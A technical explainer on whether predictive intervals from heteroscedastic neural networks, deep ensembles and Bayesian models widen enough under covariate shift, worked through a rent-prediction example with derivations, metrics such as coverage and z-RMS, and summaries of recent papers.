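# Do Predictive Intervals from Bayesian and Heteroscedastic Networks Widen Appropriately under Covariate Shift?

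## Predictive intervals, covariate shift and what appropriate widening means

A predictive interval is a range that should contain an unknown value with a stated probability, most often 95%. Neural networks for regression, which predict a number from a set of inputs, can return such an interval with each prediction. A heteroscedastic network does this by outputting a variance as well as a mean. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution, while a deep ensemble combines several networks that began training from different random weights. Users usually expect a narrow interval where training data were plentiful and a wide one where data were sparse or absent. The definition of an interval doesn't guarantee this, and testing for it requires a standard for how wide the interval should be.

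Suppose a network predicts the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area, age and distance from the city centre. Its training data cover a few thousand flats, all between 30 and 100 square metres. For one flat of 60 square metres, it outputs a mean $\mu$ of €1,200 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of €100. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$, or €1,004 to €1,396. On average, such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, as Valdenegro-Toro explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). That average depends on which flats are included, so intervals that contain 95% of rents among flats like those in the training data may contain far fewer among flats of another kind.

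### Where the new inputs lie

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and target stays the same. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, write it as two conditions:

$$P_S(X) \neq P_T(X), \qquad P_S(Y \mid X) = P_T(Y \mid X).$$

Here $S$ denotes the source data used to train the network, and $T$ the target data it is applied to afterwards. If an agency starts listing flats of 150 square metres and the market is otherwise unchanged, both conditions hold.

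Under conditional shift the second condition fails. Two years of inflation might raise the rent of the same 60-square-metre flat to €1,350. A network computes its interval from the inputs alone, so however it calculates the width, two flats with identical inputs get identical intervals whatever the year. Lawal and colleagues give a real example, a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. They trained models on readings from before December 2004 and tested them on readings from later months. At most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input. But winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its signals related to carbon monoxide concentration.

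Whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on which variables the network receives. Suppose furnished flats cost more, the new listings contain more of them, and "furnished" is not an input. This would be covariate shift if the network received all the variables, but without "furnished" it is conditional shift, because the average rent at a given area, age and distance has risen.

Covariate shift can also move inputs into different kinds of region, and a reasonable interval would behave differently in each. A *sparse region* contains only a little training data, such as a few dozen flats between 90 and 100 square metres. A *gap* lies between clusters of data. If the training set held only studios and large family flats, a flat of 60 square metres would fall in a gap, inside the overall range but with no similar flat nearby. *Extrapolation* goes beyond all the data, as at 150 square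 metres. Data on both sides of a gap limit how much a smooth function can vary within it, but past the last training point the data constrain the function from only one side, so the error can grow without limit.

Gaps in the training data are easy to overlook when there are many inputs. For example, old buildings and central locations may both be common while old central buildings are missing, and checking each input's range separately would not reveal the gap. Valdenegro-Toro calls such gaps holes in the training set.

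Source data still give some information about the size of the errors in regions where they are sparse, but none in regions where they are absent. Lawal and colleagues therefore hold that no method calibrated on source data can guarantee coverage under extrapolation. Any widening in regions without source data has to come from assumptions built into the network.

### Two sources of width

Most of the networks in question produce several predictions for one input, either because the ensemble has several members or because the method draws several sets of weights. Let prediction $m$ of $M$ have mean $\mu_m(x)$ and variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and let $\bar\mu(x)$ be the average of the means. The law of total variance gives the variance of the combined prediction:

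$$\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{spread of predicted means}}.$$

The variance of the target is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Under prediction $m$, the mean of the squared target is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over $m$ and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the two terms above.

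The average predicted noise estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the target that more data of the same kind would not remove. For example, two identical flats can rent for different amounts because one landlord needed a tenant quickly. The spread of the means estimates *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function itself that relevant data would reduce.

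Suppose five networks predict €1,150, €1,180, €1,200, €1,220 and €1,250 for the 60-square-metre flat, and each estimates a noise standard deviation of €94. The means have a standard deviation of €34, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{94^2+34^2}$, or €100, as before. If the disagreement doubles to €68 because the flat is unusual, the total rises only to €116. Because the total is found by adding variances rather than standard deviations, a large noise term can hide most of a large increase in epistemic uncertainty.

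Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, report a more extreme case. They trained networks to stand in for aerodynamic simulations of cars, and in one model the epistemic standard deviation was about 9.6% of the total. If that proportion held at every point, doubling the epistemic standard deviation would widen the interval by 1.4%.

Under covariate shift, both terms may rightly change. The true noise at a given input stays the same, but the new inputs may lie where noise is larger; rents of big flats, for example, probably vary more than rents of studios. Widening for this reason is correct if the predicted noise is right, but there is little reason to expect that far from the training data. A variance head, the output that supplies $\sigma_m^2$, learns from training targets, and Valdenegro-Toro warns against expecting its estimates to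 generalise outside the training set. He expects epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero inside the training set and higher outside it. This is a standard for judging methods, and a given method may fail to meet it.

### Bias adds error but no width

The error of a prediction has a decomposition of its own. Write the target as $y = f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true average rent and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The trained network's prediction $\hat f(x)$ depends on which flats happened to be in the training sample and on the random seed. Let $\bar f(x)$ be its average over all such samples and seeds. Then

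$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\bigr]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\bigl(\bar f(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

This follows from splitting $y-\hat f$ into $\varepsilon + (f-\bar f) + (\bar f-\hat f)$ and squaring it. The cross products average to zero because the noise in a new target has mean zero and is independent of training, and because $\hat f$ averages to $\bar f$.

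The noise term corresponds to the average predicted noise in the law of total variance, and the variance term corresponds to the spread of the means, but nothing in the law corresponds to squared bias. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) classes bias as model uncertainty, which is part of epistemic uncertainty, so the law leaves out part of the epistemic uncertainty. This is hard to fix because computing the bias requires knowing $f$.

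Suppose rents rise by €20 per square metre up to 100 square metres and by only €12 per square metre beyond that. All five networks extend the straight line, so they predict about €3,000 for a flat of 150 square metres, when the true average is €2,600. Their predictions differ by no more than before, and the interval is still €196 on either side. It contains the actual rent of roughly one or two such flats in a hundred.

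Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, base their case against current epistemic estimates on this omission. They simulated data with almost no noise in the left part of the input range, where the function oscillates quickly and is hard to learn. A deep ensemble missed the oscillations. Its members agreed, so the epistemic estimate stayed low, while the aleatoric estimate was far above the true noise.

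That inflated noise estimate has a simple cause. Hold the mean prediction fixed at $\hat f(x)$. The variance that best fits the targets under a Gaussian likelihood is then the mean squared residual,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2 \mid x\bigr] = \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2,$$

so the variance head absorbs whatever the mean gets wrong. The car simulations of Tangsali and colleagues show the effect in pure form. The simulator returns the same output every time for the same input, so there is no noise at all, and yet the fitted "noise" variance supplied most of the interval. They call it model discrepancy.

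This absorption makes intervals more reliable near the training data, as long as the network has not memorised its targets. But where there are no targets, there are no residuals to absorb, so the intervals do not reflect the bias of the straight-line networks at 150 square metres.

Deep ensembles also capture only part of the variance term, because their members share one training set and differ only in their random seeds. Jiménez and colleagues compared a ten-member ensemble with a reference that also varied the data, drawing 20 fresh training sets and training ten models on each. The ensemble's spread was smaller than the reference's. They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, which seems right as a default, though the total interval can still be too wide when the variance head absorbs bias.

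In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proves a related result for binary classification. The paper calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same distribution of predicted probabilities, the outcome's frequency equals the mean of that distribution. In such a model, once the mean is known, the spread gives no further information about the outcome, so it cannot encode bias. The theorem does not cover regression, but it suggests the same conclusion.

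### Measuring the interval against the error

Researchers use several measures, and each captures part of what a user wants. For test points $i = 1,\dots,N$ with true value $y_i$, prediction $\mu_i$, predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and interval $[l_i,u_i]$, *coverage* is the share of true values inside their intervals and *mean width* is the average size of the intervals:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[l_i \le y_i \le u_i], \qquad \text{mean width} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i-l_i).$$

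For a 95% normal interval the width is $3.92\sigma_i$, so some papers report the mean predicted standard deviation instead.

Intervals can achieve high coverage by being too wide to be useful. Lawal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to data on ship engines and tested it at speeds above the training range. With one choice of settings, its intervals covered every point but were twice as wide as the entire range of the target. Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in some subgroups. Under a mild shift, their deep ensemble covered 91% of points on average but 81% in the worst subgroup. Mean width is also inadequate on its own, because narrower intervals are better only if they still contain the true values.

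The *standardised residual* $z_i = (y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ expresses each error in units of its own predicted standard deviation. Its root mean square,

$$\text{z-RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^2},$$

equals 1 when errors are as large overall as predicted and exceeds 1 when intervals are too narrow. A few gross errors can dominate it. Ninety-nine residuals of size 0.5 and one of size 8.7 give a z-RMS of 1.00, which looks perfect, although nearly all the intervals are too wide and one is hopelessly narrow.

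The *growth ratio*, which Tangsali and colleagues define for their comparison, sets the growth of the predicted standard deviation against the growth of the error:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\bar\sigma_{\text{shift}}/\bar\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{shift}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{familiar}}}.$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, and a ratio of 1 means that interval width and error grow by the same factor. Multiplying every interval by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so intervals that were far too narrow to begin with can still have a ratio near 1. One of their models used MC dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units switched off and takes the spread as epistemic uncertainty. On an unfamiliar body style, its growth ratio for surface pressure was 0.94, but its nominal 95% intervals contained only 49% of the values across the predicted fields.

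Finally, the *width-error correlation* is the Spearman rank correlation between the widths $u_i-l_i$ and the absolute errors $|y_i-\mu_i|$. It is high when the widest intervals fall on the worst predictions. Because it uses only ranks, it doesn't measure whether the widths have the right scale. On familiar cars, the same dropout model had a correlation of 0.56, which is a useful ordering, but its z-RMS was 4.27. The deep ensemble of Lawal and colleagues had a median correlation of 0.65 under severe shift but covered 60% of points. Even perfect intervals shouldn't be expected to have a correlation of 1, because each error is a random draw and a flat with a wide, correct interval will often land near the prediction by chance. If all flats were equally hard to predict, correct intervals would all have the same width and there would be no ranking to correlate.

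### Too little width, and width in the wrong place

Suppose the rent network's errors on familiar flats have a root mean square of €100, equal to the $\sigma$ it predicts, so that its intervals have 95% coverage. Among flats above 100 square metres, the errors double to €200, but the predicted standard deviation rises by only 10%, to €110. The interval now extends $1.96 \times 110$, or about €216, to either side, which is 1.078 times the actual error standard deviation of €200. If the errors are normal, coverage falls to 72%, so the wider interval misses 28 flats in a hundred, compared with five among familiar flats.

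The same calculation for other amounts of widening, with errors doubling each time, gives:

| Growth in predicted standard deviation | Growth ratio | z-RMS | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 1.82 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.33 | 86% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 200% | 1.50 | 0.67 | 99.7% |

A rise of 10% is realistic. When Tangsali and colleagues moved a deep ensemble to estate cars, its predicted standard deviation for pressure rose by 11% and its error by 35%.

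The 72% figure depends on the larger errors scattering evenly around zero. If they came instead from a bias that made every prediction €173 too high, with noise still at €100, the root-mean-square error would again be €200 and the z-RMS again 1.82. Coverage would be about 66%, with nearly all the misses on the same side. A tenant relying on those intervals would consistently overestimate the rent.

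Intervals can also widen where the prediction is still accurate. Suppose the flats are in a suburb farther out than any in the training data, but distance affects rent there just as it does closer in. The standard deviation of the errors stays at €100, but the networks' predictions differ more, and the predicted standard deviation doubles to €200. Coverage rises to 99.99%, which looks good, but the interval now spans €784 instead of €392, and someone who uses width to decide which valuations need a surveyor will send surveyors unnecessarily.

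When the large flats and the suburban flats are pooled in equal numbers, the two failures nearly cancel. The average predicted standard deviation grows by 55% to €155, and the root-mean-square error grows by 58% to €158. The growth ratio is 0.98, close to ideal, even though the intervals are wide for the accurate predictions and narrow for the poor ones.

Evidence about any of these networks therefore has to show whether the intervals widen under shift, whether they widen enough to match the error, and whether the widest intervals belong to the worst predictions. The change in mean width settles the first question. Coverage, z-RMS and the growth ratio bear on the second, though the intervals may not need to widen at all where the error has not grown. The third requires the width-error correlation or coverage within subgroups.

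## Networks that predict their own noise

A heteroscedastic network usually computes its mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ through two output layers on a shared body. Training data contain targets but no true variances, so the network must learn the variance indirectly from the targets, using a loss function that Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994. The form of that loss determines where the predicted width depends on data.

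### The Gaussian likelihood loss

If targets follow a normal distribution around $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$, the negative logarithm of their probability density, summed over the training pairs and without its constant, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[\log\sigma^2(x_i)+\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}\right], \qquad r_i = y_i-\mu(x_i).$$

The first term grows with the predicted variance, and the second grows when the residual $r_i$ is large relative to it. Many networks output the log-variance $s=\log\sigma^2$, because $e^s$ is positive whatever the value of $s$. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026), for example, uses this form in a network that stands in for a simulator of fusion-plasma measurements. Each training point then contributes $\frac{1}{2}[s+e^{-s}r^2]$, and differentiating gives

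$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(x_i)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}\right).$$

Gradient descent moves $s$ opposite to this derivative. Suppose the rent network predicts a standard deviation of €100 for a flat. A residual of €200 gives a derivative of $-1.5$, so the step raises the variance, while a residual of €50 gives $+0.375$, so the step lowers it. The derivative is zero only when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared residual. Similar flats have different residuals, so a smooth variance function can't match every squared residual. It settles near their local average, which includes squared bias as well as noise.

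The sum in $\mathcal{L}$ runs over training inputs only, so at any other input the derivative with respect to $s(x)$ is zero, however wrong the prediction. The output there still changes during training because the same weights produce every output, but only as a side effect of fitting the training points.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is $-r_i/\sigma^2(x_i)$, so points with a large predicted variance have little influence on the mean. Seitzer and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace a common training failure to this division by the variance. Where the network fits badly at first, it predicts a large variance, which reduces the weight of those points in the loss. Training then stalls with a poor mean and an inflated width. Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's gradient by $\sigma^{2\beta}$,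 and they recommend starting with $\beta=0.5$. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not observe this failure when they trained until the mean had converged. They suspect that people who report it often stop training too early.

### Beyond the last training point

Outside the training data, the variance head's output depends on how the network extrapolates. The simplest case is a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. If that output is a log-variance, the variance grows or shrinks exponentially with distance. A rising or falling trend in the variance at the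 edge of the data may therefore continue beyond it.

Two hypothetical cities have the same average rents, and the training data in both cover flats of up to 100 square metres. In the first, the predicted standard deviation rises from €120 at 80 square metres to €150 at 100. In the second, a housing association that charges standard rents owns most of the larger flats, so the predicted standard deviation falls from €120 to €90 over the same range. Beyond 100 square metres, the log-variance continues in a straight line, so every further 20 square metres multiplies the standard deviation by 1.25 in the first city and by 0.75 in the second. As before, the predicted mean continues in a straight line, while true rents rise more slowly.

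| Floor area (m²) | Error of the mean | Predicted standard deviation, rising case | Predicted standard deviation, falling case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €0 | €150 | €90 |
| 120 | €160 | €188 | €68 |
| 150 | €400 | €262 | €44 |
| 200 | €800 | €458 | €21 |

If the true noise at 150 square metres is €100 in both cities, the first network's 95% intervals contain about 87% of rents and the second's contain less than 0.1%. The first network's coverage is luck, because the slope it learned came from the noise among flats of 80 to 100 square metres, which is unrelated to the €400 error at 150.

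Other architectures extrapolate differently. Some variance heads use the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, instead of an exponential. If $z$ is linear in the input, the variance eventually grows linearly where $z$ rises and still shrinks towards zero where $z$ falls. With smooth activations, a whole network can behave differently from a single unit. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network of GELU units that diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, becomes linear on one side and approaches zero on the other.

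There is evidence of a more orderly pattern for images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, two of them with continuous targets. As the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions moved towards the constant prediction that minimises the average training loss. Under the Gaussian loss, this constant is the mean and variance of all training targets, so the predicted variance rose with the shift.

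Kang and colleagues traced the pattern to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced internal features that overlapped less with the directions the weight matrices respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer and the constant bias terms dominated the output. This is compatible with the straight-line theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs that move ever further along one direction, while a rotated photograph has the same range of pixel values as the original.

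A full return to the constant prediction would give good average coverage if the targets were roughly normal and had the same distribution as before. It would fail if the targets shifted too. Rents in the training data average about €1,300 with a standard deviation of about €400, so the constant interval ends near €2,080, while a typical flat of 150 square metres rents for €2,600. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. They don't fully explain when the return happens or how far it goes, so it can't guarantee that intervals will widen.

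### Variance overfitting

The predicted variance can also be wrong at inputs similar to the training data. A large network can fit every training target exactly, including the noise. As it does, the residuals approach zero and the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ approaches $+\frac{1}{2}$, so every gradient step lowers the log-variance further. If the residual at a point is exactly zero, the loss there is $\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$, which has no lower bound.

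Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives the size of the discrepancy. Let $y_i$ be a training target, $\hat\mu_i$ the trained network's prediction at that input, and $y_i'$ a fresh target at the same input. Then, with the inputs fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_i'-\hat\mu_i)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_i-\hat\mu_i)^2\bigr] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat\mu_i).$$

Expanding both squares shows why. The fresh target has the same distribution as the training target, so everything cancels except the cross products, and the fresh target is independent of $\hat\mu_i$. If the rent network memorises its targets and the noise has a standard deviation of €100, the covariance equals the noise variance, 10,000. The training residuals are then zero, while errors on new flats with the same inputs have a root mean square of $\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or €141. As the network approaches this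 point, its predicted width shrinks towards zero while its predicted mean gets worse.

Regier shows the process in a problem with 200 targets and 10,000 training pairs. The mean improved for 337 passes through the data, while the match between variance and error worsened steadily. Validation likelihood peaked at pass 278, and stopping there left the mean short of its best and the variance already too small.

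The effect was much larger in the experiments of Jordahn and colleagues, who deliberately trained until the predicted mean stopped improving. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, networks trained with the ordinary loss had an average test negative log-likelihood of 212 for one electronic energy, where lower is better. That corresponds to errors about 20 times the predicted standard deviation. Multiplying every variance by a single constant, fitted to 10,000 separate molecules, lowered it to −2.28. A single constant cannot change how the variances rank, so for this target overfitting had mainly damaged their scale. On two tabular datasets, where training stopped much earlier, the variances did not collapse.

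### Fitting the variance to held-out errors

As a remedy, both papers propose fitting the variance to residuals from points that the mean network did not train on. Regier divides the data into ten parts, trains a mean network on nine, records its residuals on the tenth, and repeats until every point has a residual from a network that did not train on it. A second network then fits the distribution of those residuals. The covariance in the formula is zero by construction. In the synthetic tests, the z-RMS reached 1.23 with ordinary training. With held-out residuals, it was within a few percent of 1 in almost every case and 1.07 in the worst. Changing the loss instead, for example to β-NLL, made little difference.

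Jordahn and colleagues freeze a trained network that predicts only a mean, then fit simple variance heads to a held-out set. Each head is a weighted sum of one internal layer's features, passed through a softplus, and the final variance is the heads' average. They use several layers because the last one may have discarded information that matters for the noise but not for the mean. On one QM9 target, fitting the heads to 200 held-out molecules was enough to outperform networks that learned mean and variance together. Over 13 targets, the nominal 95% intervals covered 96.8% of test values and were about 4% narrower on average than those of ordinary networks after rescaling, which covered 95.8%.

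These methods learn from errors, but only from errors at inputs like the held-out ones. Held-out flats of 30 to 100 square metres provide no information about the €400 bias at 150 square metres. One of Regier's runs illustrates this limit. A single test case, whose target lay far beyond the training range, dominated the z-RMS so strongly that Regier excluded the run for every method.

The linear form of the heads also restricts how the predicted variance can change under shift. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a softplus of one weighted sum can only rise in one direction and fall in the opposite one. It therefore can't represent a variance that grows in every direction away from the training data, as a user would want.

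They also measured how well the heads' predicted variance separated 10,000 molecules in another dataset, Alchemy, from QM9 test molecules. Their score is the probability that a random Alchemy molecule has a larger predicted variance than a random QM9 one, so 0.5 means no separation.

| Target | Mean and variance trained together | Heads fitted to held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Highest occupied orbital energy | 0.68 | 0.87 |
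| Orbital energy gap | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Heat capacity | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Polarisability | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Enthalpy | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The held-out heads did better on five of the ten molecular properties and worse on the other five. For internal energy and enthalpy, they had the best likelihoods on familiar molecules but separated the unfamiliar ones less well than joint training did. Good variance estimates on familiar data are therefore weak evidence that the variances will widen on unfamiliar data. The test also compares variances without using the errors on Alchemy, so it can't show whether the widening matched the error.

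### Choosing a width for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers had described both problems, the small variance and its behaviour outside the data, several years earlier. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, generated data from

$$y = x\sin(x)+0.3\,\varepsilon_1+0.3\,x\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 at the left edge and about 3 at the right. A network with the Gaussian loss fitted the mean almost perfectly inside this range. Its variance was much too small there, and it did not increase outside, where the mean was poor.

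Detlefsen and colleagues made four changes, three of which still rely on residuals at training inputs. First, they built training batches from neighbouring points, because an isolated point gives no information about local variance unless the mean is already known. Second, they alternated between updating the mean and the variance, holding the other fixed. Third, they replaced the single variance with a distribution over variances, which gives the prediction heavier tails.

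The fourth sets the variance far from the data directly. Let $\delta(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of several points that represent the training set. The final variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \bigl(1-\nu(\delta(x))\bigr)\,\sigma_\theta^2(x)+\nu(\delta(x))\,\eta,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the network's own output, $\eta$ is a value chosen in advance, and $\nu$ rises smoothly from about 0 to 1 with distance. Suppose $\eta$ is €400 squared and $\nu$ has reached 0.957 at 150 square metres. The two cities' predicted standard deviations, €262 and €44 without the change, become €395 and €391. The dangerous narrow interval is gone, but the new width comes from $\eta$. A distant suburb where the predictions are still accurate would get the same €400.

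The combined method had the best test likelihood on 10 of 13 standard datasets. When Detlefsen and colleagues tried the changes separately on four datasets, the neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances helped most. This would be expected if the test points resembled the training points, since the fourth change has little effect on such points. They also warn that the method depends on Euclidean distances, which often become uninformative when there are many input variables.

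Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, use training to set the width instead. They estimate the density of the training inputs, place artificial inputs at familiar locations, and gradually move them towards lower density. These pseudo-inputs have no targets. At each one, the loss penalizes the difference between the network's distribution over variances and a fixed prior distribution, which they set to match the noise level in the data. They train the mean first so that the penalty does not disturb it.

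On artificial data whose noise varied with the input, the variance of a network without pseudo-inputs levelled off at an arbitrary value outside the data. With pseudo-inputs close to the data, the variance moved to the prior's value and stayed there further out. Segonne and colleagues also used 24 benchmark tasks, including versions in which they withheld the middle third of the data along an input feature. Their method had the best average likelihood on 2 tasks, compared with 5 for the same model without pseudo-inputs. It came closest to the prior on 23, but the penalty controls that closeness. They accept the lower likelihood in exchange for more cautious intervals, and note that the method needs a reasonable density estimate.

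Both methods can reliably widen the interval where the loss alone leaves it arbitrary. Whether the new width matches the error depends on how well $\eta$ or the prior is chosen. All distant inputs receive nearly the same width, so the width can't show which of their predictions are worst.

### Shifts towards noise that training covered

A variance head helps when the shift moves inputs towards noisy regions that the training data covered. Suppose 80% of the training flats are studios, whose rents have a noise standard deviation of €60, and 20% are large flats, for which it is €150. Later listings reverse the proportions. If the head has learned both values, its root-mean-square predicted deviation rises from €86 to €137, matching the rise in error, and coverage stays at 95%. A network that predicts a constant standard deviation of €86 would drop from 94% coverage to 79%. The head also gives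 the widest intervals to the flats with the largest typical errors.

This works only if the training data included enough large flats to estimate their noise, overfitting did not shrink the estimate, and the noise at a given input has not changed since training. The estimate does not account for noise that enters the inputs only at test time, because that noise did not affect the training residuals.

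The same reasoning applies to regions that are hard to fit rather than noisy. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) trained networks on 5,000 noise-free points from $y=x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x)$. When the networks were too small to fit the curve, the learned variance was large where the errors were large. Ensembles and dropout missed those errors because their individual predictions all followed the same wrong curve. A shift towards the badly fitted regions would therefore widen a variance head's intervals appropriately, as long as the inputs stayed inside the training range.

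Outside that range, the members of the ensemble of large networks disagreed, which produced a high variance. A single variance head lacks this source of width. Abbas and colleagues also added learned variance to ensemble disagreement in a simulated control task, where 20 very small networks predicted the motion of a swinging gymnast. Throughout training, the sum correlated with the squared error more strongly than either part alone.

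## Exact Bayesian inference and the role of the prior

A Bayesian neural network starts with a *prior*, a distribution over its weights chosen before training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the training targets under each setting of the weights, and the rescaled product is the *posterior*. Predictions average over the posterior, so the interval widens wherever plausible weights give different predictions, even with no training target nearby. How much these predictions differ far from the data depends on the prior, which is easiest to see in models simple enough for an exact calculation.

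### A Bayesian straight line

Take a line through the origin, $y = wx+\varepsilon$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a normal prior on the slope $w$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Without its constant, the logarithm of the posterior density is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w^2}{s^2}+\sum_i\frac{(y_i-wx_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

When the squares are expanded, the coefficient of $w^2$ inside the brackets is $1/s^2+\sum_i x_i^2/\sigma^2$. The targets appear only in lower-order terms, which move the peak of the posterior but leave its spread alone. The posterior variance $v$ of the slope and the predictive variance at a new input $x$ are therefore

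$$v = \left(\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2(x)=\sigma^2+x^2v.$$

With the noise level and the prior fixed, the width depends on where the training inputs lie, not on their targets. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), derives the same result for any number of inputs or fixed features.

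Suppose there are 20 training inputs, evenly spaced from −0.95 to 0.95, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a prior slope variance of 1. The squared inputs sum to 6.65, so $v = 1/(1+26.6) = 0.036$. The predicted standard deviation is 0.53 at the edge of the data and 1.08 at $x=5$.

This width is right if the true function is a line with slope 1. The prior shrinks the estimated slope by a factor of 26.6/27.6, which gives a squared bias of $1/27.6^2$, and the estimate's variance across training samples is $26.6/27.6^2$. These sum to $1/27.6$, which equals $v$, so the root-mean-square error at $x=5$ is also 1.08. The match is exact because the squared slope equals the prior variance. A true slope of 0 would give an error of 1.06, and a slope of 3 would give 1.19.

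Now let the true function be $x+0.2x^2$. It differs from the line by at most 0.18 within the training range, much less than the noise, but by 5 at $x=5$. The average prediction there is 4.8 and the true value is 10. The interval still extends 2.1 to either side, so it contains only about one in 500 new targets. Estimating the noise from the residuals would barely help, because the curvature raises the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.51.

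A model with an extra term $ux^2$, and the same prior on $u$ as on $w$, gives very different intervals from the same inputs:

| Model | True function | Root-mean-square error at $x=5$ | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $x$ | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Line | $x+0.2x^2$ | 5.3 | 1.08 |
| Line and curve | $x$ | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Line and curve | $x+0.2x^2$ | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The second model's interval width suits both functions, but its predictions are far worse when the true function is a line, because it fits curvature to noise. Twenty noisy points give little evidence for either function, so the choice between an interval of ±2.1 and one of ±12.1 depends almost entirely on the modeller's assumptions.

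### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior on functions directly, through its kernel $k(x,x')$. The straight line is a special case with kernel $s^2xx'$. In general, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training inputs and $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds those between $x_*$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Again, no target appears.

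The squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\ell^2)$, depends only on the distance between inputs. Far from the data, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_*$ is close to zero, so the variance returns to $\sigma_f^2$ and the mean to its prior value, usually zero. With $\ell=\sigma_f=1$ and the same 20 inputs, the predicted standard deviation at $x=5$ is 1.12, almost the same as for the straight line. But the predicted mean is about 0, so the error is about 5 if the true function is $x$ and 10 if it is $x+0.2x^2$. A return to the prior shows that the input is unfamiliar, but it gives the right width only if $\sigma_f$ reflects how far the function departs from its prior mean there.

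The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the variance returns to its prior value. With a single noise-free training point at distance $d$, the variance is $\sigma_f^2(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$. At $d=1$, the standard deviation is 32% of its prior value if $\ell=3$ and practically all of it if $\ell=0.3$.

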